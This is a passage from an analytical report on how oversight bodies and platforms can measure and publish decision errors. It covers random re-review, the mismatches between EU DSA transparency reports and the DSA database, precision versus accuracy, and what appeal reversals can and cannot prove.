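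At the end of the year, an outsider could take the takedown regulator's full list of 1,000 decisions and randomly pick 100 of the 400 removals and 100 of the 600 refusals. Nobody at the regulator would know beforehand which cases would be picked. A second reviewer would get each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the decision itself, the first reviewer's notes or any later complaint. If the two reviewers disagreed, a third would settle the case, since the second reviewer might be the one who got it wrong.

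Hiding the first decision from reviewers matters because people who know a decision tend to find reasons for it. DOJ OIG raised a similar concern about the FBI, where agents who knew a case well could believe a statement had support without really checking. It recommended that the FBI consider independent verification. A licensing agency would find it harder to hide its decisions, since reviewers would know whether a famous AI model is on sale. It could instead have a second team decide some applications at the same time as the first team, before the agency announces a decision.

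Sampling the refusals is just as important, because a regulator that removed only the ten most outrageous videos of the year would score perfectly on its removals, however many unlawful videos it left online. Complaints can't replace the random sample, because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone the regulator affects.

With 100 cases from each group, the second reviewer would find about 40 wrong removals and 27 wrong refusals at the careless regulator, and about five and three at the careful one. Chance might move the 40 by about eight in either direction, so 200 re-reviews would be plenty to tell the two regulators apart. To estimate the total number of mistakes, the outsider has to scale up each group separately. For the careless regulator, 40 percent of 400 removals plus 27 percent of 600 refusals comes to about 320.

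If errors are rare, the sample has to be larger. Suppose a regime re-reviews 300 randomly chosen grants and finds no errors. If 1 percent of all its grants were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. The regime can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its rate of wrong grants is below about 1 percent. For a clean sample of any size n, the upper limit p comes from

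(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives roughly 3/n. A clean sample of 30 shows only that the rate is below about 10 percent, while 3,000 would bring the limit down to 0.1 percent. If the regime finds one error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and with three errors it is about 2.6 percent.

IPCO's staff authorised 291,345 communications data requests in 2024. If a sample of 300 of these contained no wrong grants, the resulting 1 percent limit on the error rate would still allow about 2,900 in the full set. The sample also would not cover requests the staff turned down. Small, sensitive groups need their own samples, because 300 cases drawn from the whole year might include none of them. An outsider could re-review all 144 of the 2024 requests about lawyers' confidential material.

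A second reviewer who sees only the original file will be misled by the same false information as the first. David Kris, a former Justice Department official whom the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed to advise it after the Page case, made this point about omissions in a letter published with the court's orders. Finding a missing fact may require interviewing the agents who worked on the case, which is impractical to do every time. Kris therefore recommended a reasonable number of in-depth reviews, unpredictable enough that every agent has to expect one. An AI licensing agency could do the same by repeating a company's safety tests for a few randomly chosen models instead of rereading the company's report.

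### When both reviewers share the same mistake

Re-review measures whether two reviewers agree, but both may apply the same wrong standard. Suppose that 60 of the regulator's 400 removals were satire that the law protects, but the staff manual classes all fake statements attributed to bankers as fraud. A second reviewer trained on the same manual would confirm all 60 removals. The regulator could re-review 300 removals, find no errors and announce an error rate below 1 percent, when the true rate was at least 15 percent.

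A similar problem arose in Britain over an agreement that lets its agencies obtain data from American communications companies. A request about one account can bring back several years of old messages, and IPCO thought MI5 was paying too little attention to whether collecting them was proportionate. MI5 answered that the law required it to justify targeting the person, not the account. IPCO disagreed and made every agency state what period its requests for stored data would cover. Two MI5 officers who accepted MI5's reading of the law could have re-reviewed each other's requests for years without recording an error of this kind.

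At least some of the second reviewers should come from outside the regime and work from the law instead of the staff manual. The regime can also mix in test cases that a court has already decided, and publish the manual so that lawyers can object to it. If the outside reviewers keep disagreeing with the staff about satire while the staff agree among themselves, the manual is probably wrong, and retraining staff to follow it more closely would raise the error rate.

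## What compulsory platform reports revealed about data quality

A regulator could re-review its decisions honestly and still publish figures that nobody can use, for example if two of its departments count different things under the same heading. The largest test of this problem comes from social media, where European law requires the big platforms to report, in two forms that should agree, on the posts they remove and the accounts they close. These figures describe decisions by companies, but a takedown regulator would need much the same records and could easily make the same mistakes.

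Google started voluntarily publishing counts of government requests in 2010, and other companies followed. In 2018 a group of campaigners and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, which asked platforms to publish how many posts they removed and accounts they suspended, to tell users why, and to let them appeal. By then Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large platforms to publish figures on complaints about illegal content. In July 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million because its first report had left out many of these complaints. Facebook took complaints through both a special NetzDG form and its ordinary reporting button, and the dispute was largely about whether complaints made through the button counted.

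### One decision, two records

The EU's Digital Services Act replaced the German reporting rules and added a public database of individual moderation decisions. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes both the reports and the database. Platforms publish periodic transparency reports with totals, such as the number of posts removed. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish them every six months. Platforms also send a record of each decision to restrict a user's content or account to the database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. This record, which the law calls a statement of reasons, gives the restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

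The record of a removal doesn't include the post itself, so outsiders can count the posts a platform removed as hate speech but can't check whether any of them were hate speech.

Platforms also had a lot of freedom in what they entered. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that a record had 33 fields about the content in January 2024, of which only eight were always compulsory. Another 11 were compulsory in certain cases, eight were optional, and the documentation was unclear about the remaining six. In a sample of 131 million records from November 2023, platforms cited their own terms of service 99.8 percent of the time and the law 0.2 percent of the time.

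Platforms may record few posts as illegal even when illegal content is common. LinkedIn and Pinterest, for instance, say that when a post breaks both the law and their own rules, they record it under their rules. Snapchat marks such cases in a separate field, and did so for 28.9 percent of the actions it took under its rules in late 2025. Counts of illegal posts can't be meaningfully compared between a platform that marks this overlap and one that doesn't.

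The European Commission responded to the early confusion with standard templates, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). Platforms have had to use them for data from July 2025, and the first reports in the new format came out in February 2026. The largest platforms now report on the same six months, in machine-readable files. The regulation also specifies how to count orders and notices. If a platform receives one official order that lists ten posts and another that lists one, it reports two orders and 11 items. If two people complain about the same video, the platform reports two notices.

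The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (March 2026) announced that outsiders could now easily compare platforms, and could check the reports against the database on a large scale. Researchers soon tried to check the reports this way.

### Where the two counts disagree

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected all 630 million records that eight platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025 and compared the number of actions in them with the totals in the platforms' own reports for the same six months. The European Commission lists a second round of reports from August 2026, so platforms may have fixed some of these problems since.

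The table separates own-initiative actions, which a platform takes without an official order or a legal notice, from notice-based actions, which follow a complaint that specific content is illegal. The own-initiative figures cover violations of the platform's own rules.

| Platform | Own-initiative, database | Own-initiative, report | Notice-based, database | Notice-based, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
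| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |
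| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | Not separated | Not separated |

YouTube's report contains 176 times as many own-initiative actions against users' content as the database does, but the two figures for adverts differ by less than 2 percent. If YouTube had merged the two categories, the totals would have been 78 million actions in the report and 49 million in the database, and the mismatch would have looked much smaller.

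For Snapchat, the database has almost 600 times as many notice-based actions as the report, but far fewer own-initiative ones. Relabelling can't explain the gap in own-initiative actions, because the report counts 19.79 million of them and Snapchat sent the database only 2.45 million records of any kind.

TikTok's ratio looks less dramatic, but its gap of almost 90 million actions is the largest of all in absolute terms.

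Some of the mismatches involve small numbers. The law gives priority to complaints from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. YouTube reported 84 actions that followed such complaints, but the database contains only one. A platform could reconcile 84 cases by hand in a day or two.

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from this data why the counts differ. A platform might have made mistakes, read the rules differently for each source, or counted an action against several posts once in one source and several times in the other. The comparison also doesn't show which count is closer to the truth, or reveal actions that a platform left out of both.

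Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business, however, each reported own-initiative totals within 10 percent of their database counts. Together these four account for about 72 percent of all the records. This shows that a very large platform can produce two totals that roughly agree.

### Late records, odd labels and too many Dutch users

The law requires platforms to file records "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually did so on the day of the decision. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, which filed nothing on 52 days of the six months.

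A month's delay matters to a researcher studying how a platform is handling an election or a riot as it happens. It also moves decisions from one reporting period into the next, unless the researcher sorts records by decision date. But late filing probably doesn't explain much of TikTok's gap. If TikTok made decisions at a steady rate, the late records from December missing from the count would roughly cancel out the late records from June included in it.

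The labels are a particular problem for anyone studying AI-generated content. X marked nearly all of its roughly 218,000 records as "synthetic media" and only a few dozen as text, although it is mainly a site for short written posts. TikTok never used the synthetic label. A researcher who took the database at face value would conclude that nearly all of X's actions were against synthetic media and that none of TikTok's were.

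X also recorded practically all of these decisions as made without automation and on the same day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) had already listed the same contradiction at these two platforms before the standard templates came in, so the templates alone didn't resolve it.

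Even user counts can be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Adding the country's 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists still gives only 28.5 million. Google accepts in its own report that the number of users shouldn't generally exceed the number of residents and businesses combined. An outsider who used YouTube's figure to calculate removals per Dutch user would get a rate that was far too low. The researchers found this error easily because they could compare the figure with official population statistics, which YouTube had no part in producing.

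Poor records also make it harder to tell how platforms behave. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections to see whether platforms had changed their moderation to deal with the greater risk of manipulation. It found no meaningful change in the reported figures, but could not determine whether the platforms had done nothing special or the structure of the database had hidden what they did.

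### How a system can be 100 percent accurate and miss half the violations

Platforms must also report three measures of how well their automated moderation works. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system removed. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions among all decisions, including decisions to leave an item alone.

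precision = rule-breaking items removed / all items removed

recall = rule-breaking items removed / all rule-breaking items

accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions

The careful takedown regulator was wrong in 5 percent of its removals, so its precision was 95 percent. Its recall was also 95 percent among the videos people had complained about, but it would be lower among all unlawful videos online if some of them had drawn no complaints.

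Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. These can all be true at once. Suppose users publish a million posts and 100 of them break the rules. The system removes 52 of those, along with two harmless posts. Of the 54 posts it removed, 52 broke the rules, so its precision is 96 percent. It missed 48 of the 100 violations, so its recall is 52 percent. But it made only 50 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy is 99.995 percent, which rounds to 1.0000.

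Accuracy is 100 percent minus the combined error rate, so errors on rare violations barely affect it. The next table compares this system with three others on the same million posts.

| System | Violations removed, of 100 | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 99.990% |
| Removes only near-certain violations | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 99.992% |
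| Original example | 52 | 2 | 96% | 52% | 99.995% |
| Removes anything suspicious | 90 | 60 | 60% | 90% | 99.993% |

The second and fourth systems have almost the same accuracy, although one leaves 80 violations online and the other takes down 60 posts that broke no rules. A platform can often shift from one kind of mistake to the other by changing a single setting, the estimated probability of a violation at which its software removes a post. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) connects the two kinds of mistake to different rights, because a platform with low precision interferes with lawful speech and one with low recall fails to protect people from content such as illegal hate speech.

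Accuracy is just as misleading with real comments. Wei and colleagues built a crude ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9 percent were toxic. It found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42 percent of the comments it removed were harmless. Its accuracy was still nearly 95 percent, when a filter that removed nothing would have scored 94 percent.

YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for its automated moderation of users' content and 0.9996 for adverts. Read literally, this means the automated systems caught 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking items from users and 9,996 of every 10,000 rule-breaking adverts. Human moderators could have removed some of the other 9,985 items from users.

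The first figure, a recall of 0.15 percent, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of YouTube's report. Suppose automated systems took only half of YouTube's 29.95 million own-initiative actions against users' content. At the precision of 0.86 that YouTube reported, about 13 million of these would have been correct. If those 13 million were 0.15 percent of all violations, users must have posted more than 8 billion rule-breaking items in six months, or about 18 for every monthly user in the EU. That is hard to believe, so combining the recall with the number of actions requires checking exactly which items each one covers. Trujillo and colleagues cite the contrast with adverts in questioning whether the metrics are comparable, but they don't explain it. Neither recall figure is safe to quote as a measure of how well YouTube protects its users.

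Platforms could simply publish the four counts behind the percentages: violations removed, violations missed, harmless items removed and harmless items left alone. Readers could then calculate any measure from them, and would notice if two platforms had tested their systems on very different material.

### Why recall is expensive to measure

Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because a platform only has to recheck a random sample of what it removed. To estimate recall, it also has to find the items it missed, which are scattered among a vast number of harmless ones.

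Suppose one in 1,000 of the posts still online breaks the rules. Staff would have to read about 96,000 randomly chosen posts to estimate that share to within 20 percent of its true value with 95 percent confidence. In the example with a million posts, where only 48 violations remain, they would have to read about two-thirds of the posts.

Wei and colleagues show how to reduce the labelling work with stratified sampling. Software first sorts the remaining posts into groups by how suspicious they look. Staff then label a few posts from each group, and more from the groups where the share of violations is most uncertain. In a simulation, the best version needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. People make the final judgement on every sampled post, so weak software makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

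This is a serious burden, and the law multiplies it by requiring the largest platforms to report separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages. If a platform needed 96,000 labels per language, it would have to label 2.3 million posts every six months. Wei and colleagues argue that an excessive reporting duty would interfere disproportionately with the freedom to run a business. So proportionality, the principle that outsiders want to apply to a regime, also limits how much data the regime can demand. The rules already exempt most small companies from the reports. A regulator could reduce the burden further by requiring precise recall figures only for the most harmful types of content, or only once every few years.

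### What the official instructions left open

Some of the bad data is the platforms' fault. The templates clearly call for accuracy figures by language, and Facebook and Instagram supplied them for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, but a figure for Belgium can't show whether a system makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French.

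But Snapchat reasonably explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content, and that doing so is impossible for some types of content. Google complained in its report that the Commission had given no precise guidance on how to count users, and the Dutch figure suggests that Google needed such guidance.

The instructions are also ambiguous. Under them, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This works for precision, but a platform can't calculate recall from removed content alone, because the violations it missed are still online. It has to choose a wider set of items and explain its method, and two platforms can reasonably choose differently.

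Response times have a similar problem. When platforms calculate the median time they take to act on a notice, they "may" leave out cases in which they decided not to act. Suppose two platforms each act on half of their notices within two hours and take three days to reject each of the others. The platform that leaves out rejections will report a median under two hours, while the one that includes them could report a median many times longer. An AI regulator that makes part of a definition optional should expect companies to report different statistics under the same name.

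The forms should also allow some variation. YouTube departed from the standard layout by submitting separate files for adverts, which made the data harder to process. Yet those files revealed the very large difference in recall, and they showed that nearly all of the mismatch in YouTube's own-initiative actions concerned users' content. Trujillo and colleagues sensibly recommend allowing extra breakdowns of this kind under fixed conditions, along with clearer definitions and an automatic check before publication.

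Automatic checks would catch many errors. X reported slightly more moderators who were proficient in English than moderators in total, and several platforms used the wrong country code for Greece. Software could reject files with mistakes like these, and could prompt a platform to explain when it reports more users in a country than the country has people.

The templates have still made the reports easier to check. Earlier reports came in different formats, often as PDFs, and covered different periods, so researchers had to compare them with the database largely by hand. The shared format let Trujillo and colleagues do most of this work by computer. Harmonisation therefore exposed some of the data-quality problems, because inconsistencies are much easier to find when all platforms report on the same six months under the same headings.

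### Corrections and a second source

Some published figures will turn out to be wrong, so a regime should plan for corrections. The EU rules let platforms replace a report to fix an error or change a method, but platforms must label each version and keep all of them public for at least five years. Snap published its Snapchat report for late 2025 on 27 February 2026 and replaced it on 1 April with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). The replacement notice links to the original but doesn't list the changes. Anyone who quotes a Snapchat figure for that period should say which version it comes from.

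An older, voluntary example is more helpful. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that YouTube's count of 228,338,026 comments removed in early 2019 had missed some removals because of a recording error. Google revised the total and kept the original figure on the page with the reason for the change. Readers can see the size of the correction, and researchers who used the old number can find out why it no longer matches.

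Errors are easier to correct if the regime builds its totals from individually numbered records that give the date, the type of action and the rule applied. Staff can then trace a total that looks wrong back to particular cases. The EU database has many faults, but no one could have seen the gap in YouTube's figures if YouTube had published only a total. Tessa and colleagues propose also checking the public records against the platforms' internal data, which requires access that most outsiders don't have.

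The hypothetical takedown regulator's report could be checked against a better second source than YouTube's can. YouTube writes both its report and its database records, so it could leave the same action out of both. A regulator sends its orders to platforms, which can count them independently. The EU templates already require platforms to report how many orders they received from each member state's authorities, how many items the orders covered, and how long they took to comply. If the regulator reports 400 orders and the platforms report receiving 520, either someone has miscounted or the regulator is sending demands that it doesn't classify as orders.

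## What appeals can prove about errors

The results of appeals are another source of evidence about errors. Under the Digital Services Act, users can ask a platform to reconsider a decision about their post or account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions this way, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million.

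The 30 percent figure covers only decisions that somebody contested, so it doesn't mean that platforms get 30 percent of all their decisions wrong. A user who lost a holiday photo to a nudity filter has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer with 500 accounts may not bother, so contested decisions could be wrong more often than the rest. They could also be wrong less often, if many users with good cases don't know they can appeal.

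Eight large platforms sent the EU's database 630 million records of decisions in the second half of 2025. At that pace they would make about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, and 50 million reversals would be 2 percent of those. This comparison is rough because the two counts don't cover exactly the same platforms and decisions. The true error rate could be close to 2 percent, close to 30 percent or higher, because reversals don't show how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong.

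### An AI model with a "90% error rate"

American health insurers publish better figures on this. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mostly for older Americans, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year. Only 11.5 percent of the denials were appealed, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

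Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed 9.3 percent of all their denials on appeal. They upheld another 2.2 percent, and the remaining 88.5 percent were never appealed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent.

Patients suing the insurer UnitedHealth treated the reversal rate as an error rate. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) concerns nH Predict, an AI model that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It alleges that the model has a "90% error rate", apparently because more than 90 percent of appeals succeed. It also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, though that figure comes from a different insurance market. If both figures were right, appeals would have exposed errors in only 0.18 percent of denials. The model may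 be very inaccurate, but the reversal rate can't establish that. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the lawsuit has no merit.

### The minimum number of errors

Reversals are much better evidence of the *minimum* number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out what a platform's own records can prove about its mistakes. All three work at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Their paper is purely theoretical and contains no results about Meta's moderation, but readers can check the argument for themselves. It uses five quantities:

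- D is the number of removals in a defined batch, such as one platform's hate speech removals in March.
- F is the number of those removals that were wrong under the platform's own rules. Nobody knows this number.
- R is the number of those removals that the platform reversed after an appeal.
- ε is the share of the reversals that were not real admissions of error, for example because the platform restored a post as a favour.
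- b is the error limit, meaning the highest share of wrong removals that the platform declared in advance it would accept.

Suppose first that every reversal is a real admission of error. Each one then identifies a wrong removal in the batch, and no two identify the same removal. The reversed removals are therefore some or all of the wrong ones, so

R ≤ F

If a share ε of the reversals were not real admissions, they have to come out of the count, which leaves

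F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Dividing both sides by D shows that the error rate, F/D, is at least (1 − ε)R/D. If this minimum is greater than b, the platform has exceeded its limit.

R can't exceed F, no matter who appeals. If only angry users appeal, or only users with lawyers, many errors will go uncorrected and R will be far below F.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that makes one million removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has an error limit of 3 percent. The limit allows 30,000 wrong removals, and the platform has reversed 4.7 percent. To be within its limit after all, it would need at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals to be something other than admissions of error. The break-even value of ε is

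1 − bD/R = 1 − 30,000/47,000 = 36.2%

So the platform exceeded its limit unless more than 36.2 percent of its reversals were not real concessions. It could still try to show that that many of them weren't, but this is a much narrower dispute than one about whether the people who appeal are typical.

The check also works before all the appeals are in, because a partial count of reversals still gives a minimum for the number of errors. In the example, if all the reversals are genuine, the platform crosses its limit after about 64 percent of its 47,000 reversals. A platform that will eventually have 150,000 reversals would cross the same limit after 20 percent of them.

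The same reasoning applies to violations that a platform missed. If it leaves a post up and then removes it after a report, under the same rules and on the same evidence, it missed at least that one violation. Suppose a platform makes a million removals and 140,000 such corrections. Even if every removal was right, its recall (the share of violations it removed) can't be above 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7 percent. This limit is easier to get wrong, because the million has to include every violation the platform removed by any route. If another team removed 500,000 more, the true recall could be higher than 87.7 percent.

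### When a reversal counts as an error

Each reversal has to be counted in the same batch as the decision it reversed. Suppose a regulator removes 10,000 videos in June, then in July removes 100 more and reverses 150 of the June removals. A table for July would show 150 reversals and 100 removals, which would imply an error rate of at least 150 percent. Cohort counting prevents this by tying each reversal to the month of the original decision.

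Other mismatches are harder to spot. A platform's log of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty filter. When reversals seem to exceed the limit, Agarwal and colleagues would first suspect this kind of mismatch. Finding one is still useful, because it means the platform can't say which decisions its published error rate describes.

For a reversal to show an error, the person who decides the appeal must also have seen the same evidence as the first decision-maker. Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023) reported that, according to analysts of earlier insurance figures, the many successful appeals could mean either that insurers had wrongly denied the requests or that the first requests had lacked necessary documents. In the second case, the insurer may have been right to deny the request based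 on the documents it had. A regulator should therefore separately list reversals prompted by new evidence, such as the full version of a cropped video.

The removal and appeal decisions must apply the same standard. If the appeals staff restore a post whenever they are in doubt, they will reverse some removals that were correct under the stricter original test. This also happens if the rules change between the removal and the appeal.

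Finally, the platform has to declare the limit in advance and apply it to that batch. A platform that picks its limit after counting 47,000 reversals will probably pick one it has already met, such as 5 percent. A vague long-term aim isn't enough either, because one bad month doesn't prove that the platform missed it.

The EU rules fall short here. They require platforms to publish accuracy figures, but not to commit to any limit beforehand. They also let a platform define accuracy as the share of its decisions not overturned on appeal. Appeals then cannot contradict the accuracy figure, because it is calculated from their outcomes, and the platform can raise it by rejecting more of them.

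### Why few reversals prove nothing

In the invented example of two takedown regulators, the careful one wrongly removed 20 videos out of 400 and the careless one wrongly removed 160. Suppose the careful regulator explains how to appeal in every order, so 15 of its 20 wronged uploaders appeal and 12 win. The careless regulator hides the appeal form on its website, so only 11 of its 160 wronged uploaders appeal and 10 win. The careless regulator has fewer reversals even though it made eight times as many wrong removals.

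Sometimes the check can't find a problem, however bad the decisions are. If a regime lets people appeal only 2 percent of its decisions and its error limit is 3 percent, reversals as a share of all decisions can never exceed the limit. Agarwal and colleagues want such results labelled "uninformative" so that nobody mistakes them for evidence that errors are within the limit.

Appeals won't correct a mistake in the staff manual if the appeals staff follow the same manual. A regulator can also lower its count of reversals by refusing more appeals, so a fall in that count doesn't by itself show improvement.

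Only a random re-review can estimate how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong. An alarm that goes off when reversals exceed the re-review's maximum number of errors doesn't test the quality of decisions, because that maximum rises with the errors. Suppose the re-review finds that at most 60,000 removals were wrong, and then the number of errors doubles. A sound re-review would raise its maximum to roughly 120,000, so the alarm would not go off. If it does go off, the likely cause is a fault in the re-review or in the count of reversals. A limit declared in advance avoids this problem because it stays fixed when errors rise.

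### Eight fields that make a report checkable

Agarwal and colleagues list what a platform would have to publish for outsiders to run these checks. A regulator could publish the same information about its own decisions.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Batch | Rule, country, language, part of the service, method of enforcement and dates, with confirmation of cohort counting |
| Decisions | The total, and how many were open to appeal |
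| Corrections | Reversals of decisions in the batch, each counted once, and confirmed misses |
| Error limit | The figure, the date it was fixed, whether it applies to this batch or is a long-run aim, and a statement that it was set independently of the reversals |
| Source of each accuracy figure | A sample, the appeal records or a bare assertion |
| Corrections that may not be real errors | The assumed or measured share for reversals and for misses, and the break-even share for any finding |
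| Reach | Whether the check could have detected a breach, judged by a threshold declared in advance |
| Result | Finding, no finding or uninformative |

Platforms already hold most of this information. The main addition is the error limit, which a platform could set so high that it would never exceed it. To address this, the paper suggests making platforms publish the target they use internally and give a reason whenever they change it. For a public regulator, the legislature could set the limit instead.

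### Outside dispute bodies

European users can also take a dispute to an independent body at little or no cost. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

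One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, has since published a full year of figures. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* lists 10,285 decisions. The centre reviewed the disputed content in 2,907 cases, upholding the platform's decision in 1,193 and overturning it in 1,714 (59 percent). In the other 7,378 cases (72 percent of the total), the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default.

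If you count the default decisions as overturned, the platforms lost 88 percent of the time instead of 59. But a default decision is evidence that a platform didn't hand over a post. It isn't evidence that the platform was wrong about the post. The difference matters most for suspended accounts:

| What the platform did | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned, of those |
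|---|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Users who challenged a suspension almost always won by default, although the platform was right in about two-thirds of the few cases the centre could examine. The centre reviewed far more cases about posts left online, partly because it can open those posts from the user's link but depends on the platform to provide posts that have been removed.

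Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. In 2025 YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube and the centre have since made a data-sharing agreement.

Even the 59 percent isn't an error rate for the platforms. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases the centre reviewed. All of the groups' cases were about posts left online, and the centre overturned the platform in 68 percent of them. These groups document hate speech professionally, so they are likely to pick strong cases.

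*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, found against the platform in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases, but in 72.1 percent of those that got a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The 84.4 percent and the other centre's 59 percent measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

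The outside bodies are still valuable because their reviewers don't work for the platform. Appeals Centre Europe judges each case by the platform's own policies, so when it overturns a removal that the platform had upheld on appeal, it has found an error that isn't in the platform's count of reversals. But it has reviewed a few thousand cases, compared with 165 million internal appeals, so it can find only a tiny fraction of these errors.

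### Who can appeal

A person can appeal only if they know about the decision and have standing, the legal right to challenge it. The Digital Services Act provides fairly well for both. Platforms must tell users when they restrict a post or account and how to contest the restriction, and people who report a post can contest a refusal to remove it. Disputes over such refusals made up 39 percent of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes.

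People under secret surveillance seldom find out about it. The British commissioner must tell people about serious errors, but he found none in 2024, so the duty helped nobody that year. Victims and other third parties may know about a decision but often lack standing to appeal it. Many of the people a wrongly approved AI model might harm can't know in advance that it will affect them.

The requester is usually in a much better position to appeal. In the Netherlands, a temporary law of July 2024 lets ministers appeal to the country's highest administrative court when the TIB, the board that reviews surveillance requests, finds a permission unlawful. The law applies only to investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. By the TIB's count, three of its 206 refusals in 2025 involved this law. The defence minister appealed one of them and won.

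The court annulled the ruling and told the board to decide again, so the reversal rate is 100 percent, based on one case. The court found that the board had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the military intelligence service would reduce the data it collected. The facts became clear only during the proceedings, so the board may not have erred on the evidence it originally had.

The TIB complains that the right of appeal has made its work slower and more legalistic. Its rulings used to explain only why a request was unlawful. Because the court can now annul all or part of a ruling, the board writes out every legal element, including those that raise no problem. Its rulings have become much longer, some operations have waited longer for a ruling, and an appeal takes up a lot of the small board's staff time.

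The Dutch government, by contrast, calls the appeal route a success in its first review of the law, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), because it brings a dispute quickly before the highest court. The government also complains that the board sometimes took more than four weeks to rule, and suggests a legal deadline. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the interior minister said the government plans to allow appeals against all of the board's refusals in a new law due by July 2028. The minister argued that the board and the services can end up in a stalemate if there is no court to settle disagreements about what the law means.

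This is a reasonable argument, but the appeals would only push the board towards approval. A minister can appeal when the board refuses a wiretap, while the target of an approved wiretap almost never can. The court would therefore correct the board only when it was too strict, and a board that wanted to avoid long rulings and lost appeals could approve more requests. An AI licensing agency would face similar pressure if companies could appeal against refusals and nobody could appeal against approvals.

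### What to publish about appeals

A regime should publish these figures separately for each kind of decision:

| Figure | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Decisions open to appeal | Reversals can reveal errors only among these |
| People notified, and how soon | Someone who never heard of a decision hasn't accepted it |
| Appeals by affected people, requesters and third parties | Appeals from one side correct only one kind of error |
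| Time from decision to appeal, and from appeal to result | A late correction may be worthless |
| Reversals by reason | Only errors on the same evidence and standard count toward the minimum |
| Remedies ordered and carried out | Winning an appeal may change nothing |

When it gives reasons for reversals, the regime should at least distinguish decisions that were wrong on the original evidence from those reversed because of new evidence, a changed rule, a favour or a default. Otherwise an outsider has to guess ε.

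Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. A correction that late still helps someone who lost an account full of family photos, but it does little for a satirist whose video was about a bank closing on Friday.

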